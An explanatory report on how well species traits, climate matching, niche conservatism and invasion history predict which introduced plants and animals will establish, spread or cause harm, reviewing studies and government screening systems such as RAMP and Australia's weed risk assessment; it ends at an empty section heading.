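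Every plant in the data set was already invasive, so the models predict how far an invader will spread, not which species will become invasive. The 16 "traits" include the size of the native range and the temperatures, rainfall and elevations where the plant lives, which are closer to climate matching than to biology. The models also include the number of years since each plant arrived, and plants that arrived earlier occupy more ground. The percentages are for the plants used to build the models and would probably be lower for new plants.

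### Why trait models travel badly

A trait model built for one group of species in one place usually loses accuracy in other places, partly because the samples are small. *Invasiveness of plants is predicted by size and fecundity* (Jelbert, Stott and colleagues, 2015) compared plants that are invasive elsewhere with harmless relatives, both growing wild in their native range in Cornwall. The invasive species had thicker stems and produced more seeds, even for their size. Studying plants in their native range is careful design, because a plant may change after it invades, and a border service has to judge it beforehand. But the study covered only five pairs of species, and in one pair the harmless plant produced more seeds for its size.

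Larger samples have missing trait data. Nunez-Mir and colleagues had complete measurements for only 231 of their 622 plants and estimated the missing values, largely from related species. A little-known plant that has just turned up in a shipment may have almost no measurements to enter into the model.

A trait can also help a species at one stage of an invasion and hinder it at another. In the Great Lakes, fast-growing fishes were more likely to establish, but among established fishes, the fast growers spread more slowly. Suppose (with invented numbers) that fast growth raises a fish's chance of establishing from 40 to 60 percent and lowers its chance of then spreading quickly from 50 to 33 percent. Either way, about 20 percent of introduced fishes spread quickly, so a researcher who looked only at the end result would conclude that growth doesn't matter. *Plant invasion and naturalization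 are influenced by genome size* (Guo, Pyšek and colleagues, 2024), a worldwide analysis, found that the influence of plant characteristics and economic use also differed significantly between stages.

Shared ancestry makes the evidence look stronger than it is. If ten closely related invaders all have light seeds, they may have inherited that trait from one ancestor, along with many other features. A simple statistical test counts ten separate cases in favor of light seeds, when there may be only one, and another inherited feature could be the real cause. Researchers can reduce the problem by comparing close relatives, as in the pine study. But Lloret and colleagues (2005), who studied introduced plants on Mediterranean islands, point out that this limits the scope of the conclusions. For example, a rule learned from pines may not apply to grasses.

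A trait's effect depends on where the species ends up, which is the hardest problem for predicting invasion from traits. Lloret and colleagues note that an analysis of a single flora may not be able to separate traits that help everywhere from traits that help only there. The National Academies committee adds that many species look unremarkable in their native range but behave differently in a new one, sometimes with no change in their life-history traits. In those cases, measuring the traits in the native range would not have revealed the difference.

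In principle, researchers could grow each candidate species in the full range of environments it might meet and observe the results. But the committee pointed out that the test plants could escape and start the invasion that the experiment was meant to predict.

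## How does climate matching work, and what does it miss?

Climate matching predicts where an introduced species could live by finding places whose climate resembles that of its current range. Naturalists reasoned this way before ecology was a formal science. The National Academies committee's most striking example is the many plants from the Mediterranean coast that have established in coastal southern California and Chile, southwestern Australia and the Cape of Good Hope, where the climate is similar. Plants from each of those regions have also established in at least one of the others.

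Climate matching requires a map of where the species lives but no measurements of the organism itself, so an assessor can use it on a species whose seed mass or growth rate nobody has recorded. It also accounts for the species' destination, which a list of traits leaves out.

### From a map to a score

The U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service's *Standard Operating Procedure for the Risk Assessment Mapping Program (RAMP)* (2024) describes one widely used version of the calculation, which works for land and freshwater species but not marine ones.

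The assessor first identifies the places where the species is established, whether native or introduced. RAMP downloads records from a global database of sightings and specimens, and the assessor removes the unsuitable ones. The U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service's *Standard Operating Procedure* (2024) for risk summaries describes specimens from Nebraska that were mapped in Mongolia because the longitude had lost its minus sign. The assessor also removes records from botanical gardens, since a garden plant may survive only because people tend it.

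RAMP then describes each place's climate with 16 averages for 1979 to 2013. Eight measure temperature, such as the average daily low in the coldest month, and eight measure rain and snow, such as the amount that falls in the driest month. The program stores these averages for 19,852 points around the world, spaced about 76 kilometers apart, and for a finer grid of target points in North America and on US islands, spaced 15 kilometers apart.

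For each target point, the program measures how far its climate is from the climate of every place where the species lives. It keeps only the smallest distance and turns it into a score:

score of target *j* = floor[10 × (1 − *d*)]

*d* = the minimum, over all source places *i*, of √((1/*n*) × Σ (*y*ᵢₖ − *y*ⱼₖ)² / *σ*ₖ²)

Here *n* is the number of climate variables (16), *y*ᵢₖ and *y*ⱼₖ are the values of variable *k* at the source and the target, and *σ*ₖ is the standard deviation of that variable across the world. Dividing by the standard deviation puts degrees and millimeters on the same scale. "Floor" means rounding down, so scores are whole numbers from 0 to 10, with 10 a perfect match.

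Suppose there were only two variables, annual temperature and annual rainfall, with standard deviations of 10 °C and 1,000 millimeters (the numbers here are invented). The target has a temperature of 12 °C and 900 millimeters of rain, and the species lives in two places.

| Place | Temperature | Rainfall | Distance from the target | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 °C | 500 mm | √((0.3² + 0.4²) / 2) = 0.35 | 6 |
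| B | 18 °C | 1,700 mm | √((0.6² + 0.8²) / 2) = 0.71 | 2 |

The target scores 6 because A is the closer match. B makes no difference, and neither would a hundred more places like B.

The formula averages over the variables, so good matches on most of them can hide a serious mismatch in one. With 16 variables, a target could differ from the species' home by one and a half standard deviations in winter cold, match it perfectly on everything else, and still score 6. Climate variables tend to be correlated, so a mismatch in only one is unlikely. But the formula gives winter cold no more weight than the rainfall of the wettest month, even for a species that frost kills.

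The Service summarizes a whole region by calculating the share of target points that score 6 or more. For the zebra mussel, that share was 0.84. Until 2024, the Service classed a share of 0.103 or more as high. It now treats establishment as a concern at 0.002 or more, which in the contiguous United States is an area about the size of Connecticut. It then combines this result with the species' invasion history to assign a risk category.

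### Using measured tolerances

CLIMEX, another climate-matching program, can also use what biologists know about the organism. Its simpler mode compares the climates of two locations without reference to any species. In the other mode, the user enters a species' current range, its tolerance limits from experiments, and facts about its life cycle, such as whether it has a dormant stage, and the program estimates where the species could persist.

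A RAMP score measures only how closely a place's climate resembles that of somewhere the species already lives. CLIMEX can rate a place as suitable even if the species lives nowhere with a similar climate. For example, a beetle found only on a warm, frost-free island would get a low RAMP score for a cold mainland. But if laboratory tests had shown that the beetle survives at −10 °C, a CLIMEX user could enter that limit and get a higher rating.

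CLIMEX is therefore partly a trait method, since temperature tolerance is a trait. Like trait models, it has trouble with species whose traits nobody has measured.

### How accurate is a match?

The clearest test of climate match by itself comes from the U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service, which scored 356 freshwater species that people had introduced to the contiguous United States. It excluded all locations there from the calculation, so the scores were not based on comparing the country with itself, as the zebra mussel's was. Of the 58 species that scored above 0.9, 55 had established, compared with only one of the 15 that scored zero. A randomly chosen established species would have a higher score than a randomly chosen failed one about 81 percent of the time.

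Climate matching is less useful at a border than it looks, for two reasons. Established species make up 63 percent of the list, partly because many failed introductions go unrecorded, and we should expect a far smaller share among new arrivals. The test can also clear very few species, because the contiguous United States has so many climates that almost any species will match at least one. Only 15 of the 356 species scored zero.

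Other accuracy figures come from models that use more than climate. Bomford, Kraus and colleagues (2008), in *Predicting establishment success for alien reptiles and amphibians*, studied introductions to Great Britain, California and Florida. Their model correctly predicted the outcomes of 78 to 80 percent of these introductions under cross-validation. But besides climate, it used the species' success rate in other introductions, the success rates of its genus and family, and which of the three places the species was entering.

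Their table lists 72 successes and 121 failures, so predicting failure every time would have been right 63 percent of the time. Predicting success in Florida, where most introductions succeeded, and failure in the other two places would have been right 70 percent of the time. The full model improved on that crude rule by about ten points. Both climate match and the species' own success rate were statistically significant in the full model. In one version that measured climate match by rainfall alone, climate match was not significant, but the model was still right 78 percent of the time. The full model's accuracy therefore doesn't show how well climate match predicts on its own.

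Climate match and success elsewhere also help predict which freshwater fishes will establish. Bomford, Barry and Lawrence (2009), in *Predicting establishment success for introduced freshwater fishes*, used both to model 135 species introduced to ten countries and got 78 percent right.

In the Great Lakes, climate match predicted fish establishment well without using records of past invasions. Howeth, Gantz and colleagues (2016), in *Predicting invasiveness of species in trade*, compared the climate of each fish's native range with that of the region, and predicted with 75 to 81 percent accuracy which fishes had established. This single measure, which anyone can calculate from a map, came close to the 82 and 83 percent accuracy of the 2002 establishment models for the same lakes.

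### A place to live is not an invasion

Climate match did not predict which established fishes would do harm. Howeth and colleagues predicted that with 75 to 83 percent accuracy from two traits, what kind of food the fish eats and how many eggs it produces. The difference makes sense because winter temperatures can kill a fish before it breeds, but once a population has survived several winters, the damage it does depends more on what it eats and how numerous it becomes.

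Even for spread, a good climate match often doesn't lead to invasion. *Pine invasions* tested this with 12 pine species that foresters have planted around the world and that have invaded some places but not others. The researchers built climate models from the pines' native ranges and projected them onto the rest of the globe. The models correctly predicted the places where pines had invaded, but they also predicted invasion in most of the places where pines had been shedding seed for decades without invading.

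For these pines, a suitable climate was necessary but not sufficient. The models had high sensitivity and low specificity, but a border service needs the reverse when invaders are rare. The researchers suspect that competitors, seed-eaters or other living things stop the pines in the places where they fail, but they cannot confirm this from climate data.

### When the current range misleads

Climate matching assumes that climate determines where a species lives, but other factors often limit its range. A lizard may occupy only one island because it cannot cross the sea. A plant may be missing from a valley because a competitor or disease keeps it out, or because no seed has ever landed there. In these cases the species could tolerate climates outside its current range, so a match based on that range will underestimate how well other regions' climates suit it.

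Johnson grass (*Sorghum halepense*) is the standard example of how climate matching can underestimate a species' spread. It is native to the subtropics but has spread into southern Canada, where the climate is far colder than its native range would have suggested it could tolerate. Measuring the plant's tolerances directly might have given a better forecast. But if the grass adapted to the cold after it left its native range, experiments on plants from that range would not have predicted the spread either.

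Comparing averages also hides rare extremes. Suppose two towns both have an average January low of −2 °C. In one the temperature never falls below −8 °C, while in the other it drops to −20 °C about once a decade. A shrub that dies at −15 °C can survive in the first town but will eventually freeze in the second, yet a program that compares averages will rate the towns as a perfect match. The National Academies committee said in 2002 that no climate-matching model fully dealt with this kind of random variation. The 16 variables in RAMP are still long-term averages, although some are for particular seasons.

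Small warm spots cause the opposite mistake, a score that is too low. Tropical fish can live in thermal springs in parts of the American West where they would die in an ordinary stream. RAMP uses air temperature in place of water temperature, so it scores those places low even though the fish can breed there.

### Do invaders keep to their native climates?

How much these failures matter depends on how often they happen. A species' *climatic niche* is the range of climates it occupies, and ecologists have argued for years about whether introduced species keep their niche or shift to a new one.

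*Climatic niche shifts are rare among terrestrial plant invaders* (Petitpierre, Kueffer and colleagues, 2012) compared the native and invaded ranges of 50 plants that had moved between Eurasia and North America, some of which had also reached Australia. Only seven had more than a tenth of their invaded range outside their native climates, and one of those, spotted knapweed, had more than half outside. The University of Hawaiʻi, where one of the researchers worked, called a simple climate match an "outstanding predictor" of where an invader will spread. It gave the example of white clover, which has spread to cold, high ground in Hawaii, as its European range would suggest.

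All 50 plants in the study were already invaders, so we can't tell from it how many plants with an equally good climate match failed to invade. The study also counted only climates that exist in both the native and invaded regions. If a European plant turns up in an American climate that Europe lacks, we can't tell whether the plant has changed or could always have lived there. Leaving such cases out is therefore reasonable when studying whether niches change. A border service would still want to know about them, because matching against Europe's climate would miss them.

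Atwater, Ervine and Barney (2017), in *Climatic niche shifts are common in introduced plants*, studied a much larger set of 815 plants on five continents and reached the opposite conclusion. They found shifts in 65 to 100 percent of the plants, depending on how they measured a shift.

Much of the dispute is over what counts as a niche shift. *Expansion* means that an introduced species lives in climates it does not occupy at home, and *unfilling* means that it is absent from climates it does occupy at home. Petitpierre and colleagues argue that unfilling usually means the species hasn't finished spreading, and that earlier studies were wrong to call it a shift. The choice makes a large difference even in their own data, where seven of the 50 plants show more than 10 percent expansion and 24 show more than 10 percent unfilling.

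Expansion means that a species has invaded places that climate matching would have rated unsuitable, while unfilling means that it has so far not reached some places rated suitable.

The newest large study, *Climatic niche conservatism in non-native plants depends on introduction history* (Rönnfeldt, Holle and colleagues, 2026), supports the view that expansion is rare. It examined 1,566 introductions of 316 plants to eight regions. In the median introduction, expansion made up less than 1 percent of the combined niche and unfilling about 18 percent. Unfilling was lower for plants that had been in a region longer, as we would expect if introduced plants were still spreading.

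Castor bean shows how slowly a species can spread into the climates available to it, and how much geography matters. After 201 years in North America, it is missing from only 1.6 percent of its available climate niche. In the Pacific Islands, which it reached three years earlier, it is still missing from 43 percent, probably because its seeds have trouble spreading between island groups.

In the same study, the new niche was significantly more similar to the old one than expected by chance in only 45.5 percent of introductions. The test was inconclusive for the rest, because the two niches were never significantly less similar than expected by chance, so the result does not show that those plants had moved to different climates. Many plants also passed the test in one region but not in another, so a plant that kept to its native climates in Australia may not do so in Africa.

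The evidence for animals is thinner, but mostly similar. Liu, Wolter and colleagues (2020), in *Most invasive species largely conserve their climatic niche*, found support for stable niches overall, though native and introduced niches were less similar for aquatic species and recent introductions. Bates, Ollier and Bertelsmeier (2020), in *Smaller climatic niche shifts in invasive than non-invasive alien ant species*, studied 82 ant species and were surprised to find that the niches of invasive species had shifted less than those of non-invasive ones.

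A stable niche doesn't guarantee a good forecast. In *Species distribution models have limited spatial transferability for invasive species*, Liu, Wolter and colleagues (2020) tested models for 235 invasive species and found that models built in one range generally did not transfer well to another. Unfilling may be part of the reason, because a model can correctly predict where a species could live but poorly predict where it lives now.

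Among both the ants and the 316 plants, species with small native ranges moved furthest from their native climates. The prickly pear *Opuntia ficus-indica*, from Mesoamerica, showed comparatively high expansion in all eight regions. A small range is more likely to reflect a barrier or an enemy than the limits of what the species can tolerate, and it also gives the program fewer places to match. A low score should therefore reassure us less when a species has a small native range.

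### What invaded sites add

The best evidence that a species can live outside its native climate is that it already does so somewhere. In the two-variable example, suppose the species has also invaded a third place, with a temperature of 11 °C and 800 millimeters of rain. That place is at a distance of only 0.1 from the target, so including it raises the target's score from 6 to 9.

Since the formula keeps only the smallest distance, adding a place can raise a score but never lower it. Adding places therefore helps the method catch more invasions, but it can also produce more false alarms. The gain is likely to be largest when the native range is misleading. Spotted knapweed first took hold in North America in climates like those of its native range but later invaded drier places, so models based on the native range could not predict how far it would spread, according to Broennimann (2014).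 A climate match for knapweed done today can include those dry sites, and one for Johnson grass can include southern Canada.

So climate matching, as agencies practice it, already includes some invasion history. The U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service tells its assessors to use every established population, and Bomford and colleagues also included introduced ranges outside the place they were testing. We can't measure how much the introduced ranges added by comparing these results with the Great Lakes figures, which used only native ranges, because the species and regions were different. But an assessor who finds both a strong climate match and a record of invasion should not treat them as independent warnings, because the same introduced population may account for both.

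## How strong is the evidence that past invasions predict new ones?

In 2002 the National Academies committee called a plant's record of invading other regions "the most reliable predictor of its ability to establish and invade". It said the same of plant diseases, insects and other arthropods, as long as the plants they attack elsewhere also grow in the United States.

The committee supported the claim with examples. A fungus that infects a variety of wheat in Australia is just as likely to infect that variety in the United States. The Russian wheat aphid had become a pest in many of the countries it had reached, so US officials saw no need to monitor it for long before trying to control it. *The World's Worst Weeds*, a 1991 compendium, lists plants that have invaded many regions.

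Examples like these show that some species invade repeatedly, but they don't show how often a species that has invaded before fails to invade the next place it is introduced. Suppose 100 plants have each invaded one region, and 20 of them go on to invade many more. A book about those 20 would make the record look like an excellent guide, although predictions based on it would have been wrong for the other 80. The committee gave no error rates for the record and did not test it against traits or climate match. Part of its reasoning was that forecasters had mostly relied on records, but they may have done so because records are easy to look up.

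The committee itself had reservations about relying on a species' record. Some species that had invaded elsewhere had entered the United States repeatedly without causing trouble. They may still invade, because chance has a large influence on whether a newly arrived population survives. Experts who look at the same record can disagree about the threat. People may also have ignored some insects and diseases because they do little damage to plants in their native range, even though they could badly damage related plants in North America. The committee concluded that a species' record and its traits were both useful, but that neither was an adequate guide to invasions in general.

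### Which predictors hold up across animals and plants?

Broader evidence comes from Hayes and Barry (2008), who summarized 49 studies that together tested 115 characteristics in seven groups: birds, fishes, insects, mammals, plants, reptiles and amphibians, and shellfish. With so many characteristics, some will look significant by chance, so they looked for those that several independent data sets supported.

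Three characteristics consistently predicted whether a species would establish itself: a match in climate or habitat, a history of successful invasion, and the number of individuals that arrived or were released. At least four independent data sets supported each one, both within single groups of species and across groups, and no other study contradicted them.

Biological traits were worse predictors. When researchers compared invaders with other introduced species, the size of a species' geographic range and its taxonomic group were significant in two of the seven groups, but other data sets from those groups either failed to confirm the result or contradicted it. When they compared introduced species with native ones, range size, leaf area and the arrangement of the sexes were consistent predictors, but only for plants.

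Hayes and Barry's result is the best evidence that invasion history is a useful predictor for animals as well as plants. It doesn't show that history predicts better than climate match or the number of individuals released, because they counted how consistently each characteristic was associated with success, not how accurately it separated successful species from unsuccessful ones. They also warned that shared ancestry, time since arrival and propagule pressure could distort the associations.

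There is much less evidence about spread than about establishment. Climate match was the only characteristic consistently associated, across groups, with how large a range a species went on to invade, and no single group had two independent data sets supporting even that result. A history of invasion was not as reliable a predictor of spread as it was of establishment, though this may be partly because fewer studies have examined spread.

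### Tests of the record against traits

To find out whether a species' record predicts invasions better than its traits do, researchers can build one model with the record and one without it, then test both on species that weren't used to build either one. Reichard and Hamilton (1997) did almost this in *Predicting Invasions of Woody Plants Introduced into North America*. They studied woody plants brought to the continent before 1930, so each had had decades to escape. They found 235 that maintained populations outside cultivation and 114 that nurseries had sold early in the twentieth century but nobody had found growing wild.

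Reichard and Hamilton called the 235 plants invasive, but in this report's terms they were established. Only 76 of them were pests of particular concern to land managers. The models therefore predict whether a plant will escape from cultivation and persist, which is much more common than becoming a pest.

The researchers used discriminant analysis, the same method as in the pine study. They built each model from about three-quarters of the plants and tested it on the rest.

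| Model | Plants used to build it | Plants used to test it | Correct overall | Established plants flagged | Other plants cleared |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| With the record | 149 | 58 | 86.2% | 33 of 34 | 17 of 24 |
| Without the record | 233 | 51 | 76.5% | 29 of 33 | 10 of 18 |
| With the record, temperate flowering plants only | 169 | 71 | 81.7% | 45 of 48 | 13 of 23 |

In the full data set, the model with the record was more accurate by almost ten points. Its advantage looks larger when we compare each model with a guess that every plant would establish. That guess would have been right for 59 percent of the plants in the first test and 65 percent in the second. The model with the record improved on it by 28 points, and the model without the record by 12.

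However, these tests were small and used different sets of plants. With 58 plants in one and 51 in the other, the difference in accuracy is uncertain by about 15 points either way, so it could be due to chance. The model for temperate flowering plants also included the record of past invasions, but it cleared only 57 percent of the plants that had not established, about the same as the 56 percent for the model without the record.

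Even in a test on new plants, the invasion record may look more useful than it would have been when the plants arrived. The plants reached North America before 1930, but the researchers took their information from literature available in the 1990s. If a shrub escaped in Ohio in 1940 and in New Zealand in 1970, it would count as having invaded elsewhere, although an officer deciding whether to admit it in 1925 would have found no record of invasion.

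The National Academies committee cited this work as a sign that traits can sometimes predict invasions, but the most reliable variable in the models was a plant's record of invading elsewhere. More than half of the established plants had such a record, compared with 15 percent of the others.

We can use those two shares to estimate how well the record alone would predict establishment. Suppose that 10 percent of introduced plants establish, that the record flags half of those, and that it wrongly flags 15 percent of the rest. Then about 27 percent of the flagged plants would establish. A clean record would lower the risk of establishment only from 10 percent to about 6 percent.

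At that base rate, the full model's flags would also be right about 27 percent of the time, but it would flag 97 percent of the plants that establish, compared with about half for the record alone. In this case, the other variables help mainly by identifying plants that have no record. Nearly three-quarters of the flags would still be wrong, and results like this led Hulme to doubt screening.

The model that included the invasion record missed only one established plant, Oriental bittersweet, an aggressive vine in the woods and wetlands of the eastern and midwestern United States. It had about half the characteristics that the model associated with establishment. But three facts counted against it in the model: it was not known to have invaded anywhere else, it has separate male and female plants, and it comes from temperate Asia.

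Reichard and Hamilton also built a decision tree whose first question is whether a plant has invaded elsewhere. It rejected 85 percent of the established plants. Of the others, it rejected 18 percent and set aside 36 percent for further study. These figures are less reliable than those in the table, because the researchers tried several versions of the tree on all the available plants and chose the one with the fewest errors.

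Without the branch that relied on a species' record of past invasions, the tree still admitted only eight established plants, and English holly was the only pest among them. But 89 plants could not be reassessed because each lacked information on at least one trait the tree needed.

### Other tests with woody plants

Past invasions were also a good predictor in New England. Herron, Martine and colleagues (2007), in *Invasive plants and their ecological strategies*, compared 33 invasive woody plants with 215 introduced ones not known to be invasive. The best predictors were whether the plant was invasive elsewhere, how fast it grew, how far its native range extended from north to south, and whether it was a tree, shrub or vine.

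Their model correctly classified 22 of the 33 invasive plants and 204 of the 215 others, or 91 percent overall. Calling every plant non-invasive would have been 87 percent correct. Two-thirds of the plants the model flagged as invasive were invasive, a good result when only 13 percent of all the plants were. But the published summary gives no accuracy for a model without the record of past invasions, and it is unclear from the summary whether the researchers tested the model on plants they had also used to build it. The result supports the record as one of several good predictors but doesn't show how much it adds to the others.

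Among the traits, wind dispersal was associated with invasiveness in trees, but in shrubs and vines it was associated with being harmless.

In a newer comparison from the Upper Midwest, a species' invasion record was not the strongest predictor. *The Importance of Geographic and Biological Variables in Predicting the Naturalization* (2013) covers woody plants in Iowa, southern Minnesota, northern Missouri and two areas near Chicago. In the Minnesota list, 23 of 94 species had established, and in the Missouri list, 39 of 126 had. The researchers built a *random forest* for each area, a model that combines the predictions of many decision trees, and measured how much each variable helped to separate the established plants from the others.

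The best predictor in all five areas was a score based on where the plant comes from. The researchers divided the plant's native range into regions, found the share of the listed species native to each region that had established in the study area, and averaged these shares. This score accounted for 42 to 55 percent of the total importance of all the variables. Quick maturity came next, and two variables for invasion history, one for the plant itself and one for its relatives, were together about as important.

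The origin score is also a kind of record, since it depends on how other plants from the same regions have behaved. It may look more predictive than it is, because the calculation as described does not exclude the plant being scored, so the plant's own outcome affects its score. Suppose only three of the listed species come from a certain region, and one of them has established. That plant gets a score of one-third from the region, but would get zero if it were left out of the calculation. Quick maturity has no such advantage, yet it did as well as both history variables together.

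The Midwest researchers also tested Reichard and Hamilton's decision tree in Minnesota and Missouri. It reached a decision on about 72 percent of the plants in each area. Of the plants that the tree and two extended versions classified, 24 to 31 percent were harmless plants wrongly rejected, and 4 to 9 percent were established plants wrongly admitted. The random forests reduced wrong rejections to 10 to 12 percent. But the researchers chose the random forests' cutoffs using the same plants, so we should expect somewhat more errors with new ones.

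### A record at home or a record abroad?

Researchers sometimes count a plant's behavior in its native range as part of its history. Scott and Panetta (1993), in *Predicting the Australian Weed Status of Southern African Plants*, studied southern African plants that had established in Australia. Whether a plant was a weed in southern Africa explained 43 percent of the variation in whether it was an agricultural weed in Australia, and no combination of variables explained more.

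Ecologists have cited this result as support for using invasion history, but the plants are native to southern Africa. Being a weed in other regions was also associated with being a weed in Australia, but the best models did not include it. The 43 percent measures how well the model fits plants whose outcomes were already known. Scott and Panetta's forecasts for plants that had not yet arrived would be a better test. They considered 20 of those plants very likely to become weeds.

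Behavior at home may predict farm weeds well because a plowed field in Australia is much like one in southern Africa, but none of the variables predicted environmental weeds, which invade natural habitats. Behavior at home is an even worse guide for some diseases and insects. Ricciardi notes that the chestnut blight fungus and the gypsy moth, both very destructive invaders, were apparently benign or unimportant in their native habitats.

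### Does a record of spread predict harm?

The Russian wheat aphid established in the United States, as its record suggested it would, but by 2002 it had not done the damage there that it had done elsewhere. Reichard and Hamilton's decision tree rejected 88 percent of the pests and 85 percent of all the established plants, so it was little better at rejecting pests than at rejecting plants that had merely escaped from gardens. Reichard and Hamilton said the tree was not meant to predict impact.

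In *The invasiveness of an introduced species does not predict its impact* (2007), Ricciardi and Cohen tested whether fast-spreading species do more damage. They scored each species' worst documented effect on native populations from 0 (no demonstrable harm) to 7 (declines of more than 80 percent in at least two native species in several regions). Then they compared the scores with how fast each species had spread and how often its introductions had succeeded.

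For 67 species of animals, plants and seaweeds, the correlation between impact and average rate of spread was −0.04, where 0 means no relationship and 1 or −1 a perfect one. The correlation with maximum rate of spread was 0.02. Impact was also almost unrelated to the share of introductions that succeeded, with correlations of 0.06 for mammals and 0.003 for fishes. Amphibians and reptiles had a higher correlation, 0.37, but there were too few species to rule out chance.

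The Asian clam *Potamocorbula amurensis* has hardly spread from San Francisco Bay, despite ample opportunity, but has had strong effects there. Goldfish live all over the world and, according to Ricciardi and Cohen, have not caused substantial ecological impacts. In earlier work on the zebra mussel, though, Ricciardi noted that goldfish make ponds and lakes cloudy and uproot plants. The ranking counts only harm to native species, so it can miss such changes.

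Ricciardi and Cohen acknowledged other weaknesses. They could not match a species' rate of spread with its impact in the same region, and researchers may have studied slow-spreading species less. They also measured the worst local effect rather than total damage. If two weeds do equal harm in a single meadow, the one that reaches a thousand meadows does far more total damage. A record of rapid spread therefore still matters to a government, but a park manager can't use it to predict how badly the park will suffer.

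### Does a record of harm predict harm?

A species' history can also include its effects on the places it invaded. Kulhanek, Ricciardi and Leung (2011), in *Is invasion history a useful tool for predicting the impacts*, looked for records of these impacts for 19 aquatic species on a well-known list of the world's worst invaders. They found 218 articles, with 46 studies of the common carp but only one of the walking catfish.

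The team sorted the reported effects into 66 categories, such as the effect of rainbow trout on amphibians. Only 23 had enough records to test whether the effects usually went in the same direction, and they did in 21 of them. Rainbow trout, for example, harmed native amphibians in all seven documented cases. The exceptions were the effect of carp on zooplankton, which increased in five cases and decreased in five, and the effect of the mussel *Mytilus galloprovincialis* on marine snails.

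This agreement is impressive, but the method probably exaggerates it. The team counted only studies that reported a change, so a lake where trout had no effect on amphibians would not have counted against the pattern. Many of the effects would also have been easy to predict without a record, since anyone who knows that a fish eats other fish can guess that it will reduce their numbers. Kulhanek and colleagues did not compare the record with traits as predictors, and Howeth's team found that diet and egg number predicted which established fishes in the Great Lakes would do harm.

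The zebra mussel, which the team left out because others had already studied it, shows that predictions from a species' record can be right about the direction of an effect and wrong about its severity. Ricciardi compared nine of the mussel's effects on lakes in Europe and North America, including clearer water, less phytoplankton and more waterfowl. All nine went in the same direction on both continents, but the loss of native mussel species was weak or moderate in Europe and severe in North America.

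Data from North American waters did help to predict severity there. Ricciardi related the deaths of native mussels to the weight of zebra mussels attached to them. According to his model, a native population shrinks by at least half once the attached zebra mussels weigh more than about 40 percent as much as the native mussels, and almost disappears once they outweigh them. When he added data from Lake Champlain and two Quebec rivers, the observed deaths closely matched the model's predictions.

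Few species have records that detailed. Apart from carp, only seven of the 19 invaders had at least five studies that measured the severity of the same kind of impact in comparable ways. Some of those studies were also concentrated in a small part of the invaded range. For brown trout, three-quarters of the comparable studies of harm to native fish came from Australia or New Zealand, although the species has invaded many other parts of the world.

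### The common carp model

Kulhanek and colleagues had enough data on common carp to model severity. They gathered 331 measurements from 30 studies of how carp affected water plants, bottom-dwelling invertebrates, phytoplankton, nutrients and the cloudiness of the water. For most of these measures, the prediction was:

level with carp = level without carp + *b* × carp biomass

The slope *b*, estimated separately for each measure, is the change in that measure per unit of carp biomass. The team usually converted the levels to logarithms first. For phytoplankton, the model also included the time since the carp arrived.

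The team tested the model on 23 measurements, from ten studies, that they had not used to estimate the slopes. The predictions explained 91 percent of the variation. This suggests that the effects of carp in one place carry over to another, at least when we know how many carp there are.

However, the 91 percent overstates how much of the success is due to the carp's history. The model starts from the level without carp, and the test combined seven different measures. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one pond has 1,000 micrograms of nitrogen per liter, another has a cloudiness of 10 units, and carp raise both by 20 percent. A forecaster who ignored the carp would predict 1,000 and 10 instead of 1,200 and 12, and these errors are small compared with the difference between the two values. Predicting no change might therefore also have explained much of the variation in the real test.

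A forecaster would also have to predict how abundant the carp will become, because their biomass can't be measured before they invade. Most of the studies were short experiments in ponds or enclosures. Kulhanek and colleagues could not test the model under natural conditions because few people had measured lakes before carp arrived.

These results are compatible with those of Ricciardi and Cohen, because the two teams used different parts of a species' history. How fast a species spread elsewhere is a poor guide to how much harm it will do. Its effects on the places it invaded are a fair guide to the kind of harm to expect, but a much weaker guide to its severity.

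### How far does "most reliable" hold?

The committee's claim has the most support for woody plants establishing in North America. Even there, the only direct test on new plants was small, and in the Upper Midwest the origin score predicted invasions better than the record did. Reichard and Hamilton advised caution in applying their results to other kinds of plants, including annuals, which, unlike many woody invaders, rarely spread vegetatively.

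For animals, a history of successful invasion is consistently associated with establishment, but nobody has shown that it is generally the best predictor. For fishes in the Great Lakes, a decision tree without invasion history was about as accurate as a model that included it, and climate match was nearly as accurate as both. For insects and plant diseases, the committee relied on examples, and its claim applies only where suitable host plants grow.

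The evidence supports calling a species' record of past invasions one of the most reliable predictors of establishment, and often the easiest to use. There is too little evidence to rank it first for predicting spread after establishment. To predict harm, assessors should look for a record of harm elsewhere, but the lack of one doesn't prove that a species is safe.

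## What do the screening systems used by governments rely on?

Government screens for invasive species rely heavily on a species' record of invasions elsewhere, but they differ in how much they also consider its biology. Since 1997, Australia has scored proposed plant imports with a weed risk assessment (WRA), a questionnaire about the plant's history, climate and biology. The U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service uses a faster screen for animals and plants, which assigns a risk category based only on invasion history and climate match.

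### How the Australian questionnaire works

Paul Pheloung developed the Weed Risk Assessment (WRA) at the Western Australian Department of Agriculture. FAO's *Workshop exercises and discussion*, from a 2003 workshop on invasive species, lists and explains all 49 questions. Thirteen cover the plant's history and distribution: whether people have domesticated it, how well it suits Australian climates, and whether it is a weed elsewhere. The other 36 cover its biology, such as whether it has thorns, poisons livestock, produces many seeds or survives fire.

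Most questions add a point for a worrying answer and subtract a point or add nothing for a reassuring one. Unanswered questions score zero. A few questions carry more weight, such as whether the plant is aquatic, which adds five points because an aquatic plant could choke rivers and lakes. The Hawaiian version of the form, used to assess buffelgrass in *Cenchrus ciliaris* (Chimera, 2015), subtracts three points if the plant is highly domesticated, since breeding tends to remove weedy traits.

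Five questions come under the heading "weed elsewhere". Four are about whether the plant has established outside its native range and whether it is a weed of gardens and roadsides, of farms, or of natural areas. The fifth is about whether similar plants in the same genus are weeds. The assessor multiplies the points for these answers by a weight that depends on climate match, because a plant from a similar climate is more likely to behave in Australia as it has abroad. At the highest weight, a plant gets two points for having established abroad, four for being a farm weed, and four for being a weed of natural areas. An assessor who has not run a computer climate match must use the highest weight, so uncertainty about climate counts against the plant.

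If people have repeatedly introduced a plant and it has never established, its risk score goes down (by two points on the Hawaiian form).

According to the Australian Department of Agriculture's *Weed Risk Assessment system*, Australia allows imports of plants that score below 1 and rejects plants that score above 6. It also keeps out those that score from 1 to 6, pending further evaluation. The developers set these cut-offs using the same 370 plants, mostly weeds, that they used to build the system.

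Assessors need to answer only ten questions: two on history, two on undesirable traits and six on the rest of the plant's biology. This lets them assess little-known plants, but a plant can also score below 1 because nobody has studied it.

### Elephant grass with and without its record

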